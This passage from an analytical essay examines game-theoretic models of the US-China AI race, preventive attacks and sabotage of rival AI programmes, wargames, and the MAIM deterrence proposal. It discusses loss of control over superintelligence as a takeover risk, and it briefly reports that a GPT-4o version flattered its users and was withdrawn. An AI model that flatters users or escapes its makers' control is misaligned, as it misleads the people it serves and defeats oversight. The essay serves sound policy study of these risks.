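The difference comes from how much the declining state keeps after the shift. If fighting would destroy 20%, the declining state could keep up to 24% of the total on the best credible terms, but a hard bargainer would leave it 4%. An analyst who put the chance of lasting dominance at 7.5%, as in the earlier chain of four beliefs, would still prefer a deal in every row of the middle column. Against a hard bargainer, the same analyst would prefer to attack if fighting would destroy 5%, 10% or 20%.

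Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and governments don't use such tables to decide on war. But the table suggests that how a dominant state would treat the others matters about as much as whether it becomes dominant. Patell and Guest think that credible restraint could be hard to achieve if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain and abuse a decisive advantage. They think it more realistic that rivals would remain uncertain, in which case some reassurance might keep their concern below the level at which they would attack.

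Beliefs can also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Evidence that clears up uncertainty about AI could therefore make a government willing to go to war, much as better knowledge of Hitler did in Britain.

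### Cheap attacks make deals fragile

The middle column also shows that deals are most fragile when war would do little damage. The rising state can offer its rival some of what both states save by avoiding war, so it has less to offer when a war would be less destructive.

A nuclear war would destroy far more than a third of what either side values, so no forecast about AI would make war worthwhile for the declining state if its rival offered the best terms it could credibly promise. Even if the rival bargained hard, a war that destroyed 90% of what both sides value would make sense only if the declining state thought its rival was about 90% likely to become dominant. As before, a limited attack such as sabotage is the greater worry.

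Lee (2006) argues in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* that a shift in power is likely to lead to war if the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick victory through movement and surprise. He expects the shift to pass peacefully if that state has an attrition strategy and would have to wear its opponent down. He compared this theory with three others across twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. Leaders who plan for a quick victory presumably expect a war to do them less damage, so his argument fits the model, though twelve cases are limited evidence.

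The threshold also depends on how much a war next year would destroy. The calculation above assumes 20% of everything, but a rising state with a decisive advantage might be able to take what it wanted with almost no damage. It could then demand more, and the threshold would drop from 52% to about 36%.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, while a successful war could end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready for a Soviet attack indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on deterring each other. An endless and very expensive AI race could tempt states to fight for the same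 reason, even if neither side pulled ahead.

### An attack may only buy time

In the model, war permanently eliminates the loser. An attack on an AI programme would probably achieve much less, because the victim could repair its data centres and hire new researchers.

Suppose a strike would only delay the shift, letting the declining state keep a 60% share for two more years. Those two years are worth about 1.2 years' output, compared with 9.6 for the decisive war in the example. The state would then face the same problem again, with a rival that had more reason to be hostile. So the 14% threshold for an attack that destroys only 5% is too low if the attack just causes a delay.

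Delay is more valuable if the attacker can use the time to catch up or to reach a settlement. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can prompt a limited preventive strike, since a state may act to protect its bargaining position long before its rival overtakes it. But the attacker can't keep the conflict limited on its own. If the victim retaliates, an operation meant to destroy 5% of the total may destroy half of it.

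### Slow shifts can be dangerous too

Krainin (2015) showed that a fairly slow shift in power can also cause a preventive war if the shift lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after some delay. Powell's condition makes this easy to overlook because it compares one period with the next, which draws attention to sudden jumps in power.

The earlier numbers illustrate the first of these results. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases by five percentage points a year, from 40% to 95% over 11 years, and fighting destroys 5%. If the declining state looks only one year ahead, it never has reason to attack, because each year's change is too small. But in year 11 its rival will be able to claim most of the future by force, and that claim is worth about 10.3 years' output today. Even if the rising state gave away everything until then, the declining state could get at most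 9.7 years' output from peace, compared with 11.4 from attacking at once.

A government that doubts a sudden intelligence explosion will happen could therefore still see a reason to attack a rival whose AI was improving steadily. Slower progress does help, though, by giving both sides more time for talks and the declining state more time to build up its own strength. In the example, a war that destroyed more than about 12% of the total would not be worth starting at the outset. If the whole shift happened in one year, the threshold would be about 33%.

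### How often does this cause wars?

The mathematics shows that a fast shift in power can defeat a deal, but not how often this happens. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell himself had doubts, observing that his condition seems to require a very large shift and that states can usually offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence he found came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more willing to give a friendly governor the power to veto individual budget items. A change of a few seats in a legislature can transfer a great deal of power overnight, but it is less clear what could cause such an abrupt change between countries. An intelligence explosion is one of the few candidates anyone has proposed.

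Some historical cases also conflict with the models, which predict that a state gaining power will try to keep the peace until it is stronger. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. A government that leads in AI might not wait either. The basic model also assumes that both states can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro drop this assumption in other work on states that invest in secret.

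The rising state could remove the problem by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers once did something similar when they expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make gains too. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has developed the idea that states can negotiate over power itself.

But such transfers carry their own risks. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more, and the result was a war that both countries wanted to avoid. A state might be equally reluctant to give up advanced chips if its rival could use them to gain a decisive advantage. Smaller concessions are safer. In one version of the model, Powell calculates that if war would destroy 20% of the total, a single concession is sure to cause fighting only if it changes the probability of victory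 by at least 25 percentage points.

### If superintelligence makes everyone richer

The argument so far has assumed that the total to be shared stays the same from year to year. Superintelligence might increase it enormously. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the benefits should be large enough that some way of dividing them would look clearly better than war to every state. Whether this makes a deal easier depends on how a war would affect the growth.

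If the winner of a war could still build superintelligence afterwards, the prize for winning would grow as well. This year's output, which the rising state can hand over immediately, would become trivial by comparison. A very large increase in wealth would then lower the 52% threshold in the example to about 45%, making a deal slightly harder.

The result is different if a war would prevent the growth, perhaps by destroying the chip industry. Suppose the declining state is certain that its rival will gain a decisive advantage. It would keep 24% of the future total on the best credible terms, and peace would then be worth more to it than an attack even if superintelligence only doubled the total. If the rival bargained hard, the declining state would keep only 4%, and the total would have to grow more than elevenfold for peace to be worth more.

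A state that expected none of the wealth would not care how large the total was. Even a generous share might not be enough because, as the essay also argues, many people and institutions want power for its own sake. Growth can't raise every country's rank, even if it makes them all richer, so a government that cares mostly about rank could turn down an offer that would make its citizens many times better off.

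## Accelerate or hold back: models of the race

A government that neither attacks its rival nor reaches a deal still has to decide how fast to develop its own AI. Going faster improves its chance of finishing first but leaves less time for safety work, so the government is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. They disagree about whether two self-interested states would ever hold back, mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous racing is, how much winning is worth and what each side can see.

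### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster.

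A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a level of care equal to *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They are more careful when skill matters more, because shortcuts then help them less in the race.

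The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when enmity is at its maximum and *µ* is 2.

| Whose skill the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can judge when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Reducing enmity between teams makes disaster much less likely. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

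Extra competitors can occasionally make the race safer. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

The teams in this model can't stay out of the race or respond to what the others do. Later models give states at least one of these options.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Suppose two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, but with probability *r* it loses everything, for example because it can't control its own AI. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the one that does faces the same risk.

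Racing alone is worth 100(1 − *r*), which is more than 60 if *r* is below 0.4. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, but if both race, each gets less than 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it trusted the other to keep its own.

If *r* is above 0.4, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Both states might still race, because a state that holds back alone gets nothing. The outcome then depends on how confident each state is that the other will hold back.

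| Risk to a racer (*r*) | Value of racing alone | Value to each if both race | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 71% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 20% |

Expecting an intelligence explosion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to race. If the explosion makes winning worth 200 instead of 100, racing alone stays attractive until *r* reaches 70%. But if the faster pace raises the risk of losing control from 30% to 50% and the prize stays the same, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

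In a trust dilemma, one side can start a race because it wrongly believes the other is already racing, so it matters that Rendall and colleagues doubt whether China is racing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to avoid ending up at the winner's mercy. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and an advantage that large suggests the AI's abilities grew too fast for safety methods to keep up. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower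 their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They think a non-negligible chance of any of these disasters would be enough to make both states prefer joint restraint. That doesn't follow, because in the game above the total risk would have to exceed 40%. Three independent dangers of 16% each would just pass that threshold, but three of 5% each would give a total risk of only 14%. The threshold depends on how much states value holding back. If joint restraint were worth 90 instead of 60, the threshold would fall to 10%.

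The payoffs in their own example favour restraint much more strongly. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees a more than 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why they think even quite unreliable verification could support an agreement.

But they also describe a case that shows how much trust a state may need before it holds back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one, even though it is 80% confident that China would hold back.

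### What is second place worth?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat both dilemmas as possible. In their model, two countries race to develop AGI, and one of them is certain to succeed. The first gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as new weapons, uncontrolled AI and war.

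The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost *c*. This gain is the increase in the country's chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 20. If *c* is above 20, the countries are in a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma.

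A huge prize doesn't have to cause a race if the loser gets most of it too. Raising *B*, the loser's payoff, from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from racing from 20 to 5. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser from conquest, second place is worth more and restraint is easier. Katzke and Futerman assume the opposite, that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. That assumption makes racing more tempting, so their conclusion holds only if the dangers are very large.

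A second version of the RAND model runs the race over many rounds. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game. Until then, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. They can agree to hold back, with the threat that if either ever accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This threat can deter acceleration even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the countries expect enough rounds for the punishment to matter.

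For example, suppose accelerating alone is worth an extra 20 if AGI arrives in that round, and the shared cost is 5. Compared with a joint race, each country earns 1 more per round if both hold back, and a lone accelerator earns 2 more. By the model's formula, restraint lasts only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 30%. If countries expect an intelligence explosion very soon, one that cheats may win before its rival can punish it.

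The model leaves out one of the main reasons for slowing down, which is to give researchers more time to make AGI safe. In the model, a country's pace affects who develops AGI first but not when it arrives.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result. In his model's first version, the United States and China play a single round and sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible once he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

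Repetition helps cooperation in one RAND model and hurts it in the other. Both results are consistent with game theory, because repeated play makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Abraham and colleagues note that if both countries know which round will be the last, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma breaks down. Neither has a reason to hold back in the final round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. In both models, cooperation becomes easier when racing is more dangerous for everyone.

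### Does a second racer add to the danger?

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate has no safety reason to hold back. If the harm doubled when the second country accelerated, each country would have the same threshold for holding back whatever its rival did. Above that threshold, each would hold back even if the other didn't, so neither would need to trust the other.

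Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines this assumption directly. Two players each decide whether to set off recursive self-improvement. Whoever does so gains 1, and each process causes an expected harm of *r* to both players. (Here *r* measures damage compared with the gain, so it can be greater than 1.)

If the harms add together, both players are better off going ahead when the harm is below ½. Between ½ and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, going ahead is a mistake even if the other player does.

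If a second process adds no harm, a prisoner's dilemma never occurs. Below 1 both players go ahead and benefit, and above 1 they are in a trust dilemma. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since doing so won't change whether the house burns down.

He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between, depending on why people would lose control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one project is about as dangerous as two, but if control depends on how careful each team is, every project adds a separate chance of disaster. If two independent projects each have a 20% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 36%. A government that believes control depends on care has a reason to slow down on its own.

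Conitzer also asks why anyone would end up in the bad outcome of a trust dilemma, when the natural default is not to start the process. His best explanation is that developers pushed ahead with weaker AI for years, so everyone expects them to keep going even though the danger has changed.

### A pause out of self-interest

A low probability of disaster can still justify restraint if the disaster would be bad enough. The two-state game doesn't capture this because it gives a state zero both for losing the race and for losing control of its AI. If *r* is only 15%, racing alone is worth 85, compared with 60 for joint restraint, so restraint fails. But if losing control of superintelligence left a state with −167 points instead of zero, racing alone would also be worth about 60.

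*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. The paper assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. The result depends mainly on *C*, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe victory. It also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

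Their formulas give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low:

| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each will pause only if the other does | *C* above 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning at equal speeds | *C* below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7: the leader pauses and the follower races | *C* above 3.7 |

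Equal rivals face a trust dilemma in the middle range. The problem is different in an unequal race, because the leader's advantage lets it be careful, while the follower sees a pause as a chance to overtake. Persuading the leader that superintelligence is dangerous would therefore not be enough to stop the race.

Both states become more willing to pause if the winner gains less or if they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. For equal rivals, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. Strong evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming could therefore encourage racing unless it also convinced governments that the danger was greater.

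The model makes pausing look safer than it may be, because it assumes that if a state pauses and still wins, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might end before anyone knew how to control such a system. The 15% figure is also poorly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. That is an estimate of the overall danger from AI, not of how much danger a government would avoid by slowing down.

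They argue that governments may be closer to the thresholds than people assume, because concern about losing control has grown since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but setting up an institute does not show that a government would give up a chance of superintelligence.

### What each side can see

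In the models so far, except the repeated games, each state chooses its pace without seeing what its rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two competitors adjust their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. The competitors are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

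If the risk is low, the competitors race. If it is high, racing constantly is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival didn't. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or keep to the pace of safety research, and both competitors prefer the second outcome. Faster progress in safety favours restraint, partly because companies then give up less growth while they wait.

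The restrained outcome requires the leader to slow down or stop while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. Only then do they advance together. In a contest between states, the leading government might find this hard to accept, because it would be giving up the lead that made it feel secure.

The timing of restraint may also matter. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by pausing and the AI it had already built would remain dangerous during the pause. If both states wait for clearer evidence of danger, neither may want to stop by the time they have it.

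Secrecy makes restraint even harder. In one version of the model, a company's progress stays hidden until it releases its AI, so a company that stops holding back can gain a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep holding back only if this delay is short enough. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic has unreleased models.

Openness helps here, though knowledge was harmful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because these competitors can respond to each other. In the Armstrong model, teams choose only once, so learning about a rival's skill only tells them how much risk to take. When competitors can respond, seeing a rival speed up allows them to punish it, and the prospect of punishment gives everyone a reason to hold back. States that want restraint therefore need to know whether their rival is accelerating more than they need to know exactly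 how far ahead it is. Unfortunately, much of the same evidence would reveal both.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In all these models, speed is a source of danger. Two chapters in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues differ on whether that is right. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend to do with it. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because there are no missiles to count, and much of the progress is in code and data that outsiders can't see.

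She concludes that quick and fairly open progress could be safer than a long wait. States would have less time to misjudge each other, and AGI might then help them avoid mistakes. For example, it could estimate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how sanctions might backfire. If both sides used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely results of a move.

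Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that fast, unrestrained competition makes disaster likely. He gives evidence that companies already cut corners, though he doesn't respond to Kreps directly. In 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change. But Brundage points out that companies kept releasing models with obvious faults, and they would have fixed more of these first if better testing were the whole explanation. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

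Governments would face similar pressure once they relied on AI for defence. Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone understands what is happening. The superpowers took years to make the Cold War somewhat stable, and they set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months with AI.

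Whether shortening the dangerous period helps depends on how much more dangerous each year becomes. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% a year for 20 years, the total risk would be about 33%. Getting through the period in three years would be safer only if the yearly risk stayed below about 12.5%, about six times the original rate. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Brundage's examples are a reason to expect the yearly risk to rise when developers hurry.

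Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timelines. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so she compares a fast race with decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts from November 2026 are much closer to his. If they are right, the long wait that worries Kreps won't happen even if nobody tries to speed up.

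Her argument is stronger on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress reasonably well, for example through their compute use and published test results. But she recognises that a state might gain by hiding its work while its rival was open. Competition increases the temptation to hide work, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study suggest.

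## Attacking or sabotaging a rival's AI programme

A government that expects to lose the race, and doubts that its rival will hold back, might try to damage the rival's programme. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, secretly damaged the machines that Iran used to enrich uranium.

In his chapter on this danger in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller uses "preventive attack" loosely, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations as well as air strikes. He notes that preventive war is usually illegal, whereas striking an enemy who is about to attack may be legal. A government that bombed a data centre because of what its owner might build in two years would have trouble claiming that an attack was imminent.

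### Attacking a state that isn't arming

In Powell's model, power shifts from one state to the other without either choosing it. But a country will get superintelligence only if someone there invests in it, and its government could decide against that. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied power shifts that result from investment in *Known Unknowns* (2014) and found that peace holds if the rival can see the investment. A state won't start building new weapons if it knows its rival would attack before they were ready, so the rival never has to attack.

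Peace is much less secure if a state can hide that it is arming, because it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this, so a lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, and the rival may attack a state that isn't arming at all.

Suppose a rival would lose 30 if a secret programme succeeded and 15 if it attacked to stop the programme. If the rival has no evidence either way, it should attack once it thinks the programme is more than 50% likely to exist. In equilibrium, the suspected state builds just often enough to keep its rival at that threshold. If it built more often, its rival would always attack. If it built less often, its rival would never attack without evidence, so the state would gain by building. Half of the rival's attacks without evidence therefore hit a state that is building nothing. If the rival would lose only 3 by attacking, the threshold falls to 10%, and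 nine in ten of these attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming.

Better spying helps, even if it's imperfect. Suppose a state would gain 30 if it succeeded in building in secret and lose 40 if it were attacked. Even if its rival attacked only when it had evidence, building would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below about 43%. Above that level, the state has no reason to build, so its rival has no reason to attack.

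Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the months before the invasion, UN inspectors found no sign of an active nuclear programme. But Western intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so American officials gave the lack of evidence little weight. They also expected an easy victory, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made them more afraid of leaving Iraq alone. Investigators later established that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Other accounts attribute the war more to the Bush administration's wider aims and its exaggeration of the evidence, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't prove it.

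A government suspected of working on superintelligence could find it even harder to prove its innocence than Iraq did. Its companies may run enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and satellite pictures don't show what the chips are doing.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what could lead a state to attack a rival over AGI. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, to do so quickly, and to give the first state that develops it a lasting lead. They would also have to believe that an attack could achieve something without bringing unbearable harm to their own state, which is hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons.

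Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess what the technology can do, and it may be better at attacking and at defending itself against retaliation. It is also now the declining state in the bargaining model, because its advantage will shrink if its rival catches up.

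The danger of an attack may continue after one side wins the race. China might decide against attacking an American programme and then face an American attack on its own programme a year later. A promise not to attack would therefore have to cover the period after the breakthrough, when the leader would have the least reason to keep it.

Mueller also doubts that leaders would choose war. He points out that AI can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to attack and deterrence then fails. States have had many motives to attack in the past 80 years, but wars between them have been rare. China's leaders might prefer to let the Americans develop the technology first, steal what they can and then use it better, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

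Since fear of AGI makes an attack more likely, warnings about AGI can do harm. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. Keeping politicians ignorant of a technology that could change the world seems crazy, but politicians who understand its potential may be more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that the US government has little influence over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

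### What players do in war games

No country has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game created by RAND in which competitors may attack each other's AI programmes with cyberweapons, military force or other means. RAND uses the game to study when competitors resort to such attacks, what makes their rivalry more or less stable, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks that players take. It has drawn only hypotheses from the early plays.

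*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in other RAND exercises, players who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response to a rival's programme. This is some evidence that beliefs matter in the way Burdette and Demelash would predict.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six more sessions, which RAND ran in 2025. Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the American president's national security team. They learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair flaws in software, and that American spies were rapidly losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and the evidence pointed to China but was not conclusive.

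Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some described the situation as "use it or lose it". They had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do, or even how far similar American models had got. They also couldn't tell whether China had ordered the attacks, had lost control of its AI or was not involved.

The scenario may have encouraged this boldness, since the Americans' access was shrinking while they talked and no participant had to live with the consequences. But Debs and Monteiro associate this combination of urgency and ignorance with attacks on the wrong target.

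RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. A government in that position could blame a rival for something its own citizens had done, or fail to notice that a rival was attacking it.

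### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

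They argue that if a rival builds superintelligence, it could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would leave every other state at the rival's mercy. A government that takes both possibilities seriously has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it thinks more likely, and even the rival's allies might want the project to fail.

The paper sets out a ladder of measures that a worried state could take:

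1. It spies on the project to learn what its rival is doing.
2. It secretly sabotages the work, so that training produces a disappointing model.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs data centres or power stations.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can already sabotage a rival's AI programme, probably without bombing it. A state could bury its data centres to protect them, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its rivals could sabotage the site before it opened, or use insiders to damage the project afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, but that it can deter those powers only if they all recognise this.

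*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments and companies would have to work to keep this arrangement stable. It recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. The paper also wants governments to develop cyberweapons that make bombing unnecessary and to keep advanced chips away from regimes that might not respond rationally to threats.

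Two of the measures require some cooperation. States would agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They would also allow inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out some of the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

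Delaney distinguishes predicting that this will happen from recommending that governments encourage it, and he estimates how likely it is. As before, he gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three.

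If Delaney is roughly right, MAIM is a serious possibility but not the default. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the last two are hard to estimate separately, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to fight back.

### Seeing what to stop

Political scientists at RAND were among the first to object. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr wrote that he and his colleagues had also doubted that a government's intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

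Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this problem comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think rivals can see much of each other's AI work, because security at most AI companies is so poor that a well-funded government can obtain their information. Delaney agrees that China could probably follow technical progress inside American companies, but thinks it would find the consequences much harder to predict.

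Even good access to an AI company can leave a lot of doubt about how fast it is progressing. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and still thought the company's progress could have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence agency would need a more precise estimate, and would have to make it from stolen documents while the company tried to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But a government can respond to uncertainty by waiting, and a policy of sabotage commits it to acting. In the earlier example, an attack with little downside made sense even when the suspected programme was only 10% likely to exist. MAIM favours limited attacks with little downside, which makes each mistake less harmful but also gives states reason to attack on weaker evidence.

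### Where the line would be

A threat to attack works best if the other side knows what would provoke the attack. Mazarr sees no obvious point in AI development at which a state should attack. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step gave China a reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a clear line, which they call an intelligence recursion. They mean fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI helps people. The original paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person.

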